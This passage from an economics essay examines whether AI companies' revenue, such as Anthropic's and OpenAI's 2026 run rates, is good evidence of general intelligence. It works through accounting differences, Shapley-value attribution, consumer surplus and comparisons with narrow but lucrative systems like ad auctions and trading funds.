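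The premise about growth held up well in the months after he wrote. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its revenue run rate had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years, according to announcements Willison collected. Continued tenfold growth would have brought the run rate to about $38 billion by the end of July, and You and Bye report that it reached $65 billion. But computing may limit how long this lasts. One reply to Larsen estimated that Anthropic's supply of computing would only roughly triple in 2027, so another tenfold year would require the company to earn about three times as much from each unit of computing.

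### Whether only AGI could earn trillions

The premise that high revenue implies general intelligence needs more support, because ordinary businesses can also earn large sums. Walmart, for example, takes in about $700 billion a year without selling general intelligence. Defenders of the premise argue that an AI company could not reach $10 trillion in revenue without selling to almost every industry. They reason that if its AI were much worse than people at some important skill, it could not do the jobs that require that skill, and sales would stop well short of $10 trillion.

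This would be convincing if every missing skill affected most of the economy, as an inability to learn on the job might, but some skills affect only part of it. An AI that could not do manual work might still sell trillions of dollars' worth of office work. It might not even have to do all office work. The world may already spend around $10 trillion a year on engineering, medical and legal expertise. A company with no competitors could earn a large share of that with a system that was exceptional in those fields and poor at many other things.

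In response to such cases, one defender of the argument conceded that AI not much better than today's might reach $10 trillion after another decade of spreading through the economy. The defender instead argued from speed. An AI company that reached $10 trillion by 2029 would not have had time to build a specialized product for every industry, persuade each one to reorganize, or replace the established firms that refused, so it must have sold something that fits into existing jobs the way a person does.

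A likelihood ratio shows how much difference speed makes. The probabilities in this table are illustrative, not estimates from data. The last column starts from a 20% chance that the company's system is AGI.

| Observation | Probability if AGI | Probability if not AGI | Likelihood ratio | New chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion a year within three years | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 67% |
| Not within three years | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 5% |
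| $10 trillion a year within fifteen years | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 31% |
| Not within fifteen years | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 5% |

Earning a given sum is strong evidence of general intelligence if a system does it within three years, but weak evidence if the system had fifteen, because a less capable system has a much better chance of reaching that sum over the longer period.

The table's results also depend on who is right about how quickly AGI would be adopted. Suppose that regulation and reorganization would slow down even AGI, so that it had only a 0.3 chance of earning $10 trillion within three years. Failing to earn that much would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.78 and lower the chance of AGI only from 20% to 16%, so Patel's inference from low revenue would lose most of its force. The inference from high revenue would weaken less. Its ratio would drop from 8 to 3 if nothing else changed,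 but slow adoption would hold back lesser systems too. If their chance of earning $10 trillion fell from 0.1 to 0.04, the ratio would be 7.5.

### The growing puppy

One reader objected that Larsen's argument was circular, like concluding that a puppy is a mutant because it has doubled in size over the past few weeks. The reasoning is that if this growth continues, the puppy will outgrow Clifford, the house-sized red dog of the children's books, and only a mutant could grow that large.

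If earning $10 trillion in revenue requires AGI, people who expect AGI to take 20 years will expect Anthropic's growth to slow long before it reaches that figure. Pointing to Anthropic's past growth will not persuade them, because they need a separate reason to think it will continue.

One reply was that puppies are a poor comparison for AI. We have seen many dogs stop growing, whereas AI could in principle do everything that people do in the economy, so its growth has no known limit. This reply answers the puppy example better than the underlying objection, because the lack of a known limit is not evidence that growth will continue.

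A stronger reply is that revenue companies have already earned is evidence, although the objection is right that a projection of $10 trillion is not. Anthropic reached a $65 billion run rate in July 2026, and people who thought AGI was near had considered this more likely than people who thought AI was close to its limits did. The result should therefore move both groups somewhat toward believing that AGI is near.

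### Revenue trends as forecasts of AGI

Some forecasters extend revenue trends until AI accounts for most of the economy. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a simple version. Frontier AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year in December 2025, and their revenue was growing about 4.1-fold a year, so it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. You and Bye start from the higher revenue of August 2026, assume threefold annual growth, and calculate that revenue would match the current world economy in about six years. They call this calculation very naive and use it only to show that either growth will slow within six years or AI will have reshaped the economy.

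Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, considers extrapolating revenue to forecast AGI useful, but much weaker than forecasting from what AI can do. He notes that OpenAI's revenue would give a different date from that of the chipmaker Nvidia. He also questions whether revenue will keep growing at a constant percentage, because startups' growth usually slows as they get larger. Forecasters could instead use the record of earlier fast-growing companies, but none of those grew to the size of the world economy, so that method would imply that AGI never arrives. Lifland concludes that predicting how the revenue trend will change requires thinking about AI's capabilities, which extrapolating revenue was supposed to avoid.

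Projections also depend on the period chosen. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first quarter of 2026. One participant in the forum discussion *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* calculated that this pace would mean about 80-fold growth over a year, to $800 billion, and called it stupid to project that. By the end of July, Anthropic would have reached about $120 billion at the first-quarter pace and $38 billion on the tenfold yearly trend. These two reasonable projections differed by a factor of three after only seven months, and the actual figure of $65 billion was far from both.

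In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* nevertheless adopted revenue as one of three ways to forecast a milestone called Automated Coder. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecast relates the leading company's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a composite score of model ability, rather than to the date. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points of ECI. This method lets the forecast account for anything that changes the pace of AI progress, such as a slowdown in building data centers.

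This partly answers Lifland's objection, but the forecasters still have to guess how much revenue corresponds to Automated Coder. Revenue can also rise for reasons that ECI does not measure, such as when a company uses more of its computing to serve customers. The forecasters allowed for this by assuming that growth would soon slow from tenfold a year to between five- and sevenfold. They give the most weight to a different method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. He chose the inputs for each, so this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be. The forecasters also acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views.

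A more cautious approach is to compare revenue with earlier forecasts. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, said in a 2025 conversation with his colleague Barnett that in 2023 he had expected the leading AI companies to take about ten years to reach revenues of $30 billion to $100 billion a year. By 2025 he expected them to get there in 2028 or 2029. Surprises like this led him to shorten his estimate for AI that can do any remote job from 40 years to 30. He gave revenue more weight than the models' rapid progress in mathematics, because mathematicians do only a tiny part of the economy's work and most jobs depend more on adapting plans and carrying out simple tasks competently. OpenAI and Anthropic had each passed $40 billion by August 2026, so even his revised forecast was too slow.

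Erdil's method avoids the circularity objection because it uses only revenue that companies have already earned. It also produces much smaller changes than Larsen's argument. Revenue that arrived years early shortened Erdil's estimate by only ten years, to 30. How much a revenue surprise should change a forecast depends on whether better models or wider adoption caused the surprise, and revenue alone doesn't show which.

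### Intelligence and income in people

Among people, income is only weakly correlated with intelligence. Tarmo Strenze's 2007 meta-analysis combined studies that tested people's intelligence and recorded how they fared later in life. It found a correlation of about 0.2 between intelligence and income, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If both follow a bell curve, people in the top 1% of incomes would average only about 8 IQ points above the mean. Intelligence correlated more strongly with the status of people's occupations (more than 0.4) and with their education (more than 0.5). Occupation was therefore a better indicator of intelligence than income was.

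The relationship between earnings and intelligence may also disappear at high incomes. In 2023 Marc Keuschnigg and colleagues compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on the cognitive test for military service. Average scores rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then leveled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, or 15 IQ points. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Keuschnigg and colleagues suggest family background and early success that leads to more success as likely reasons.

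Companies can build on early success too, so an AI company that earns twice as much as its closest rival may not have the better model. The finding about occupations probably also applies to AI, so a list of the jobs an AI does well, as in Nilsson's employment test, may be a better measure of its generality than its total sales.

The figures from these studies do not apply directly to AI. Everyone studied already had general intelligence, so the results show how income varies among general intelligences, not how well it distinguishes them from narrow systems. Each person also has a limited number of hours to sell, whereas a company can run millions of copies of a model, so its revenue can grow a thousandfold without any copy becoming more capable. A wage is closer to what customers pay for one copy's work on one task, but AI companies' revenue totals do not show that amount.

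Patel also points out that people vary enormously in how much they contribute to knowledge work, and the best account for a disproportionate share of its value, while all copies of a model are about equally capable. He argues that a model that matches the median worker will therefore earn less than its test scores suggest, but that revenue could rise explosively once models match the best people. If he is right, revenue could understate AI's progress for years and then catch up quickly.

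## What an AI revenue figure counts and how much of it the model earned

Patel and Larsen draw opposite lessons from AI companies' revenue, but both treat that revenue as known. In early October 2026, Axios put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion, and about a week later the Financial Times put it at nearly $50 billion. Technology shares fell, and Hindustan Times' *The AI boom is threatened by an epidemic of unreliable numbers* describes the markets as "flying blind".

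Both figures for OpenAI's annualized revenue may have been right. The lower figure was net. An anonymous source cited in Wheatley (2026), *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, said the higher figure, $68 billion in this account, included the gross revenue of OpenAI's partners so that investors could compare it with Anthropic's.

### Run rate and booked revenue

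Both of OpenAI's figures were run rates rather than booked revenue, which is what a company records as sales over a period that has ended. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, both OpenAI and Anthropic calculate run rates by multiplying four weeks of revenue by 13, except that Anthropic multiplies one month of subscription revenue by 12.

For a company growing as fast as Anthropic, annualized revenue depends heavily on the period used to calculate it. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic's revenue run rate tops $65bn, a source says* (2026) noted that second-quarter sales implied only about $46 billion a year. Understanding AI (2026), a newsletter, gives a run rate of $81 billion for October. Anthropic's prospectus, which it had to publish before selling shares to the public, adds the booked figures.

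| Anthropic's revenue | Amount |
|---|---|
| Calendar year 2025 | $4.6 billion |
| Twelve months to September 30, 2026 | $35 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026, times four | $46 billion |
| Run rate at the end of July 2026 | $65 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026, times four | $68 billion |
| Run rate in October 2026 | $81 billion |

In the autumn of 2026, someone could therefore have defended putting Anthropic's annual revenue at either $35 billion or $81 billion. The Next Web advised readers to treat the $65 billion figure with caution, because it came from an unnamed source shortly before a share sale and was based on the fastest month so far. That was reasonable, but later results supported the figure. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports booked revenue of $16.96 billion for July to September, slightly more than a $65 billion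 run rate implies. A run rate is in effect a forecast that sales will stay level, so it underestimates the next year's revenue when sales are growing.

The difference between run rate and booked revenue has a modest effect on Larsen's argument. His starting point of about $10 billion at the end of 2025 was a run rate, and Anthropic's booked revenue for that year was less than half as much. Starting from the booked figure delays each of his dates by about four months if revenue grows tenfold a year, or about 13 months if it doubles each year.

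Investors often call a run rate "annual recurring revenue", a term from subscription companies, but most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay according to how much they use Claude. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that these customers accounted for about $3.8 billion of its $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025. They can cut their spending at any time, for instance when a rival releases a better model. The run rate is therefore a less reliable forecast, but perhaps a better sign of what customers think of the current model, since fewer of them are paying under a contract they signed a year ago.

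### Gross and net sales

Many customers buy AI models through a cloud provider such as Amazon, which sends the bill and keeps a share. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) gives the example of a customer who pays a cloud provider $100 for an AI service. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's share as an expense. On some partner sales, OpenAI records only the part it keeps.

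Accountants choose between these methods by asking which company is the "principal" and which is only an agent. The principal controls the service and is responsible for delivering it. Anthropic considers itself the principal when Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells Claude. OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal for sales on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI counts only its 20% share of those sales. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business could reasonably reach different conclusions.

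OpenAI's figure isn't consistently net either. The Decoder notes that the company reports its revenue before subtracting the 20% it pays to Microsoft.

If the whole gap between $68 billion and $50 billion came from Azure sales on these terms, customers would be spending about $22.5 billion a year on OpenAI's models through Azure. OpenAI would count $4.5 billion of that as its own revenue, and the other $18 billion would appear only in the gross figure.

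A source told Axios that switching to net reporting would lower Anthropic's revenue by 6% to 10%. The 2025 accounts fit that range. Reuters calculates that cloud marketplaces kept about 16 cents of every dollar they collected for Claude, and they handled 47% of Anthropic's sales, so their fees came to about 8% of its revenue. But the fees have since grown faster than sales. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) reports that fees to cloud providers and other sales partners were $2.7 billion higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. The increase alone equals about 17% of revenue for the half-year.

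Subtracting 17% from Anthropic's October run rate of $81 billion leaves about $67 billion, compared with OpenAI's net $50 billion. The gross figures are $81 billion for Anthropic and roughly $70 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic therefore led by about $17 billion net and $11 billion gross. Comparing Anthropic's gross figure with OpenAI's net one would have shown a lead of $31 billion, nearly half of it due to the difference in accounting.

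### Profit before training costs

Profit figures vary even more with how they are calculated. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates how much of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was left after various costs, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) reports results from further down the accounts.

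| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 |
| Left after the cost of serving customers | 13.9 |
| Left after partner fees, sales and marketing too | 10.7 |
| Adjusted operating income, which leaves out some expenses | 1.6 |
| Operating income | −0.7 |
| Net income | −80.7 |

Anthropic's net loss has little to do with selling AI. About $72 billion of it is an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares, and on similar instruments. As Anthropic's valuation rose, so did the value of the shares it owed the lenders, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treats the notes as already converted and considers the company profitable.

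Training and research account for most of the drop from $10.7 billion to an operating loss. According to Hindustan Times, the investment firm Coatue proposes valuing AI labs on their earnings before training costs, an idea the newspaper compares to WeWork's notorious "community-adjusted" earnings. The proposal is defensible because training is an investment in a future model, and the profit on serving customers shows whether the current model covers its costs. Oil companies similarly report earnings before the cost of exploration.

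The comparison is imperfect because an oil field keeps producing for decades after exploration stops, while an AI model can lose customers within months. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, and both Zvi and Understanding AI suggest that some customers had moved to OpenAI. If a lab must keep training new models to retain its customers, that training is a running cost. Under a profit test like the one in the Microsoft–OpenAI contract, Anthropic would reach $100 billion in under five years at the $10.7 billion pace, but would never reach it on its operating income.

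But the profit on serving customers is better evidence of a model's ability than the final result. A company can raise its revenue by selling below cost, and high sales are then weak evidence of what the product is worth to customers. Anthropic took in almost seven times what it spent on serving its paying customers, so below-cost pricing cannot explain its sales. The later lines in the table depend more on financing and on how the company buys computing. Rijo reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. The company attributed this mainly to $5 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs more than capacity reserved years ahead, and $2 billion in charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Neither expense is a sign that Claude had become less capable.

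### Following one customer's $100

Adding up the revenue of several AI companies can count the same money more than once, because the companies buy from each other. Suppose a programmer pays $100 for a coding app. The app maker pays $70 of that to a model company, the model company pays $45 to a cloud provider for computing, and the cloud provider spends $20 on chips.

| Company | Receives | Pays to the next company | Keeps |
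|---|---|---|---|
| App maker | $100 | $70 | $30 |
| Model company | $70 | $45 | $25 |
| Cloud provider | $45 | $20 | $25 |
| Chip maker | $20 | – | $20 |
| Total | $235 | | $100 |

Each company reports its own revenue correctly, but the four reports add up to $235 when the final customer spent $100. Counting only what the final customer pays gives $100, and so does adding up what each company keeps after paying the next one.

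In its 2026 study of the AI economy, the research firm Exponential View measured both what users spent and what each type of company kept. The economist Brad DeLong summarizes its first-quarter figures in *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*. Users spent $30 billion on generative AI. After the companies paid one another, app makers kept $2.5 billion (about 8%), model makers $5 billion (about 17%) and data center operators $22.5 billion (75%).

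DeLong reports chip purchases separately. Chip designers took in almost $100 billion that quarter, more than three times what users spent on AI. Data center operators buy chips to serve customers for years to come, so most of that money reflects what they expect of future AI. Adding it to users' spending would mix current sales with expectations.

Exponential View's annual total includes more than what users spend on AI. In an interview, Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, its founder, Azeem Azhar, says that spending on generative AI outside China came to $110 billion in the year to June 2026, and that June's spending implied an annual rate of $175 billion. The total covers purchases by businesses and consumers, but also what AI labs pay cloud companies for training. It therefore counts the same money twice if OpenAI spends part of a customer's subscription on training, and includes money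 that no user spent if investors pay for the training instead.

By October 2026 Exponential View put the whole industry's run rate at $345 billion, according to Understanding AI. That is nearly double the June figure. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic grew by only about a quarter between August and October, so the June and October industry totals may not cover the same things.

Such totals can vary widely depending on the definition used. In *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, Dubach compares three widely cited figures for companies' spending on AI that analysts published in 2025. The largest is 40 times the smallest, but Dubach concludes that none is wrong. After removing double counts from a list of 68 vendors, Dubach gets a floor of $63 billion to $73 billion.

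Cloud companies' AI figures are especially hard to break down. Microsoft announced an AI run rate of $37 billion in April 2026, and Amazon announced one of $25 billion in July. Hindustan Times calls both "black boxes". Some of the revenue may also come from the cloud company's own investments. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic has committed to spend $110 billion on Amazon's cloud. When Anthropic pays for computing with money that Amazon invested, Amazon gains AI revenue before any user has bought anything.

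### Dividing the credit between a model and its distribution

Even accurately counted revenue has several causes. Suppose a software company with a large customer base adds an AI model to its product. A newcomer with no customers would earn $10 million a year selling the same model. The company's distribution, meaning its brand, sales staff and existing customers, would bring in $20 million a year from a product without AI. The model and the distribution together bring in $100 million a year.

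The simplest approach is to credit the model with all $100 million in revenue, since every sale involved it. By the same reasoning, the sales staff would also get credit for $100 million, and the total credit would be twice the actual revenue.

Another approach is to measure each contributor by the sales that would be lost without it. If sales would fall from 100 to 20 without the model, the model contributes 80. If they would fall from 100 to 10 without the distribution, the distribution contributes 90. These contributions add up to 170, more than the actual 100, because most of the sales require both and are credited in full to each.

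The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced a solution to this in 1953, now called the Shapley value. Each contributor's share is the average amount it adds when the contributors join one at a time, taken over every possible order of joining.

| Order of joining | The model adds | The distribution adds |
|---|---|---|
| Model, then distribution | 10 | 90 |
| Distribution, then model | 80 | 20 |
| Average | 45 | 55 |

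The model's share is $45 million and the distribution's is $55 million, which add up to $100 million. With three contributors, the average covers six orderings, and with four it covers 24.

None of this accounts for competition. If the software company could switch to a rival model and still earn $90 million, its current model is worth only $10 million more than the rival.

| Credit to the model | What it measures |
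|---|---|
| 100 | The sales of products that contain the model |
| 80 | The sales that would disappear if no model of this kind existed |
| 45 | A fair share of the sales, treating both contributors alike |
| 10 | What the company would lose by switching to the rival's model |

The 10 matters most to a manager negotiating with the model's maker. Anyone using revenue as evidence of AGI should give it less weight, because it would be just as low if both models were AGI. Similarly, two equally brilliant surgeons in one town are each easy to replace with the other, even though both are highly skilled.

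The Shapley value is a fair way to divide money but a poor measure of ability. Suppose the same model goes to a company with better distribution. This company would also earn $20 million without AI, but it earns $200 million with it. The model's share rises from $45 million to $95 million, although its ability is the same.

The 80 comes closer to what AI adds to the economy, but the 10 that the model earns alone may be the best indicator of AGI. A system that matched people across most cognitive tasks could do much of the marketing, selling and customer service itself. As models approach that level, what they earn alone should rise toward what they earn with help. They would still earn less alone for reasons unrelated to ability, since a newcomer lacks a reputation and software cannot sign contracts in its own name.

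Actual contracts divide the money differently again. When cloud marketplaces sold Claude in 2025, they kept 16% and Anthropic received 84%. Anthropic probably got this share partly because more than one marketplace offered Claude and customers could also buy it directly, so no single marketplace was essential. The split reflects bargaining power and doesn't show that Claude caused 84% of the sales, particularly since Anthropic itself told investors that the cloud providers' sales networks let it reach customers at a scale that would be hard for one company to match.

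### Companies of one person and an AI

The same question arises when founders describe a business as run by one person with AI, which seems to show that AI can do the work of a whole staff. If the founder takes the place of distribution in the earlier example, the AI alone would earn $10 million, the founder alone $20 million, and both together $100 million. Calling this an "AI-run company" credits the AI with all $100 million, but its Shapley share is $45 million. If the founder could have earned $90 million with a competing model, this particular AI added only $10 million.

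The description usually leaves out other contributors as well. Suppose the founder finds customers through an advertising platform. Neither adds anything without the other, but together they bring in $20 million without the AI and $100 million with it. The three contributors can join in six orders. The AI adds $10 million in the four orders where it joins first or second and $80 million in the two where it joins last, for an average of about $33 million. Counting the platform cuts the AI's share from $45 million to $33 million, although the business and its sales are the same. An account that names only a founder and an AI therefore gives the AI some of the credit that belongs to freelancers, suppliers and platforms.

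Revenue per employee has the same flaw. Zvi quotes Anthropic's figure of more than $6.6 million in revenue over the previous twelve months for each of its roughly 5,300 employees. But almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud providers, whose salespeople are not on its payroll. A company with ten employees could multiply its revenue per employee by ten by moving nine of them to an outside agency.

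Success stories also leave out the people who failed. If 10,000 people start a business with the same AI and one makes $100 million, that founder's skill, timing or luck probably explains the success more than the AI does, because the other 9,999 had the AI too. The typical result would be better evidence of what the AI can do. Knowing which decisions the founder made would be better still. A founder who chooses the product, notices the AI's mistakes and changes the plan when sales fall may be supplying the abilities that the AI lacks.

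### Benefits that never become revenue

Revenue can also make an AI look less useful than it is, because its maker may keep only a small share of the benefit. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2.2% of the benefits of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Competitors copied new ideas and prices fell, so most of the benefit went to consumers.

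At that rate, every dollar an innovator keeps corresponds to about $45 of total benefit. That multiple doesn't apply to AI revenue, because Nordhaus was measuring profit above the normal return on investment, and most revenue goes to pay costs. The method fails for a company like Anthropic, which had an operating loss in the first half of 2026, because multiplying a loss by 45 would imply that Claude had made the world poorer. Nordhaus's figure is also an average over thousands of innovations and half a century, and some innovators, such as drug companies with strong patents, can keep much more than others.

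The estimate does support the claim that a technology can be very valuable without making its inventors rich. AI companies are already passing some gains on to customers. Tom's Hardware reports that, according to Anthropic, Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through a lower price and greater efficiency. A customer who ran the same tasks on the newer model would pay Anthropic about 40% less.

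Consumer surplus is the benefit users receive beyond the price they pay. If someone would pay up to $30 a month for a chatbot and gets it for $20, the surplus is $10. If the chatbot is free, the surplus is $30 and the company has no revenue from that user. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and Understanding AI estimates that only about 8.5% of them paid for a subscription. The free version may run on less capable models, but good legal advice from it still has value to the user, and OpenAI's subscription revenue doesn't include that value.

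A free service has no market price, so economists have to find out what people think it is worth. Erik Brynjolfsson and Avinash Collis developed a way to do this for services such as search engines and social media. They asked people how much money they would accept to give one up for a month. In some experiments they paid a few participants to give up the service, which gave people a reason to answer honestly.

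Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the consumer surplus from generative AI in the United States at $172 billion a year by early 2026, up from $112 billion a year earlier. That is more than the $110 billion that Exponential View counted as spending by businesses, consumers and AI labs everywhere outside China in the year to June 2026. The value to the median user tripled over the year while the total rose by 54%, so unless the number of users fell sharply, the benefit became more evenly spread, with typical users catching up with those who already valued AI highly.

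Consumer surplus does not measure intelligence either. People would also want a lot of money to give up online maps, which are narrow systems. The amount depends on the available alternatives too. Someone who would demand $50 to go without every chatbot for a month might demand only $2 to give up ChatGPT if they could still use Gemini. Adding up separate estimates for each product can therefore badly understate the value of AI as a whole.

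Businesses receive a surplus too, but hardly anyone has measured it, and for some it may be negative. Hindustan Times says that bosses respond with "a blank stare" when asked how they measure their returns on AI. DeLong thinks nobody knows whether users spent their $30 billion because the models were already useful or because they wanted to be ready for better ones. To the extent that customers are experimenting, revenue overstates what the current models do for them.

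### Which way each error pushes

The table shows how each choice affects the apparent earning power of an AI.

| Choice | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Using a run rate as if it were the past year's sales | Too high while sales grow | Anthropic: $81 billion instead of $35 billion |
| Counting partner sales gross | Too high | Anthropic: $81 billion instead of about $67 billion |
| Adding up every company's revenue | Too high | $235 instead of $100 |
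| Leaving training out of profit | Too high | Anthropic: up to $10.7 billion instead of a $0.7 billion loss |
| Crediting the model with every sale | Too high | $100 million instead of $80 million |
| Crediting only its advantage over a rival | Too low | $10 million instead of $80 million |
| Ignoring free use and benefits above the price | Too low | $172 billion a year for US consumers |

Errors that overstate earnings weaken any argument that high revenue implies AGI, such as Larsen's. The accounting disputes matter little, because if revenue grows tenfold a year, switching Anthropic from gross to net revenue delays his dates by only about a month. Attribution matters more. If only 45% of the revenue is attributable to the models, the delay is about four months, and if only 10% is, the delay is a year. Slower growth lengthens all of these delays. If revenue doubles each year instead, the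 one-year delay becomes more than three years.

Patel's argument that low revenue implies the absence of AGI is weaker if revenue understates the value that models produce. In August 2026, the wages of the world's knowledge workers were about 290 times the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic. Adding the entire estimated US consumer surplus from AI to the two companies' revenue would reduce that ratio to about 110. The true ratio could be lower, because this estimate omits the surplus of businesses and of consumers in other countries, or higher, because some of the surplus comes from entertainment and from other companies' models. To close the gap completely, uncounted benefits would have to be about 175 times the US consumer estimate.

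Comparing a company's revenue with its own earlier revenue avoids some of these problems, because an error that stays the same share of revenue cancels out of a growth rate. But that share can change. Cloud providers handled 11% of Anthropic's sales in 2023 and 48% in the first half of 2026, so part of the growth in its gross revenue is money that the cloud providers kept.

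## Narrow systems that earn a great deal

Even an exact figure for what an AI system earned by itself would not show how many kinds of work it can do, because some of the most profitable software does only one task.

### Advertising and trading

Google and Meta make most of their money by choosing which ad to show each person. When someone opens Instagram, advertisers compete for the space in an automatic auction. One advertiser might offer $20 for each sale and another $5. A machine-learning model, trained on records of what people click on and buy, estimates the chance that this person will buy from each advertiser, say 0.5% for the first and 4% for the second. The $20 offer is worth 10 cents on average and the $5 offer 20 cents, so Meta shows the second ad, and it earns more from the same space as the model's predictions improve.

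In 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, Google took in $209 billion from advertising and Meta $115 billion, according to their annual reports. The models that chose the ads could not have drafted a contract. Google's business would have met the $100 billion threshold in the Microsoft–OpenAI agreement. Its parent company, Alphabet, made a net profit of $100 billion in 2024 alone, and about three-quarters of its revenue came from ads.

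The models account for only part of these sales. Google paid Apple $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser. Meta's predictions depend on data about its users, and after Apple let iPhone owners block tracking, Meta expected to lose about $10 billion in sales in 2022. But even if the models accounted for only a tenth of the two companies' 2021 ad revenue, that would be $32 billion, nearly as much as Anthropic's total revenue in the twelve months to September 2026.

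Small improvements to such a system can also be worth a lot. Meta said in 2025 that a new model had increased purchases and other responses to ads by about 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook. If ad revenue rose by 3% as a result, Meta would gain about $6 billion a year, more than Anthropic's revenue for all of 2025.

Trading systems can be just as narrow. Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund trades on faint statistical patterns in market prices. According to Gregory Zuckerman's history of the firm, *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), Medallion made more than $100 billion in trading profits between 1988 and 2018, with an average return of 66% a year before fees. Robert Mercer, who later helped run the firm, reportedly said it was right on 50.75% of its trades.

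That is enough if the fund trades often. If each trade wins or loses $1, the average gain is 1.5 cents per trade. After 10,000 independent trades, the expected gain is $150 and luck typically moves the result by about $100 in either direction, so the fund has about a 93% chance of being ahead. After a million trades, the expected gain is $15,000 and luck typically moves the result by $1,000, so a loss is practically impossible.

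A narrow system can't earn more than its market will pay. Renaissance keeps its Medallion fund to roughly $10 billion because larger trades would move prices against it. Advertisers worldwide spend about $1 trillion a year, so even an ad system that captured all of that spending would earn far less than $10 trillion, Larsen's upper limit for what an AI company would earn when AGI arrives. Narrow systems have earned $100 billion, but none has come close to $10 trillion.

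### Walmart and Toyota

People who doubt that revenue measures intelligence often point to large ordinary companies.

| Company or system | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Walmart | $681 billion in revenue | Year to January 2025 |
| Toyota | About $315 billion in revenue | Year to March 2025 |
| Google's ads | $209 billion in revenue | 2021 |
| Meta's ads | $115 billion in revenue | 2021 |
| Medallion | More than $100 billion in trading profits | 1988–2018 |
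| Anthropic | $35 billion in revenue | Year to September 2026 |

Walmart and Toyota are weaker examples than the advertising systems, in which a machine makes the central decision. Walmart has about 2.1 million employees, all of whom have general intelligence, and it spends about three-quarters of its revenue on the goods it sells, so its sales do not show how much a narrow machine can earn.

Google's total revenue is therefore a poor guide to the abilities of Gemini, its general-purpose model. Anthropic, by contrast, told investors that "substantially all of our revenue" comes from AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

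### A sceptic's question

In an online debate in May 2026, a sceptic of near-term AGI asked whether anyone would really defend the claim that narrow AI can't make much money. The sceptic thought AI companies' revenue could have several explanations, including an investment bubble and products that are useful but narrow.

One sceptic gave the example of Jersey Mike's, a sandwich chain whose sales grew by about 15% a year between 2022 and 2025. At that rate the chain would eventually outgrow today's US economy, but nobody would conclude that it was going to invent AGI.

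One defender of the revenue argument accepted that a sandwich chain growing as fast as Anthropic would signal dramatic economic change, not AGI. But the defender argued that language models are different because they become more like AGI as they become more useful, and that revenue tracks how useful they are.

This reply holds only if new revenue comes from new abilities. Google's advertising revenue grew more than sixtyfold between 2004 and 2021. Its ad system became much more useful to advertisers in that time, but it was still a system for placing ads. Revenue growth is better evidence of generality if the company is being paid for more kinds of work than before.

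Another participant thought that even if technical problems stalled progress toward AGI, existing models could drive significant economic growth, given enough computing power and time for companies to develop new ways of working. If so, rapid revenue growth would be likely with or without AGI, and its likelihood ratio as evidence of AGI would be close to 1.

### Measuring breadth

One way to measure how widely a company's revenue is spread is to calculate an effective number of sectors. Write each sector's share of revenue as a decimal, square it, add up the squares, and divide 1 by the total:

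effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

| Shares of revenue | Sum of squares | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| One sector with 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 70%, 20% and 10% | 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54 | 1.9 |
| Twenty sectors with 5% each | 20 × 0.0025 = 0.05 | 20 |

The company in the second row sells to three sectors, but its revenue is about as concentrated as if it came equally from two. Squaring the shares gives large sectors more weight, so a company can't raise its score much by making token sales in many fields. A company that earned 91% of its revenue from programming and 1% from each of nine other fields would have an effective number of only 1.2 sectors. Competition regulators use the same sum of squares, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to measure how far a few companies dominate a market.

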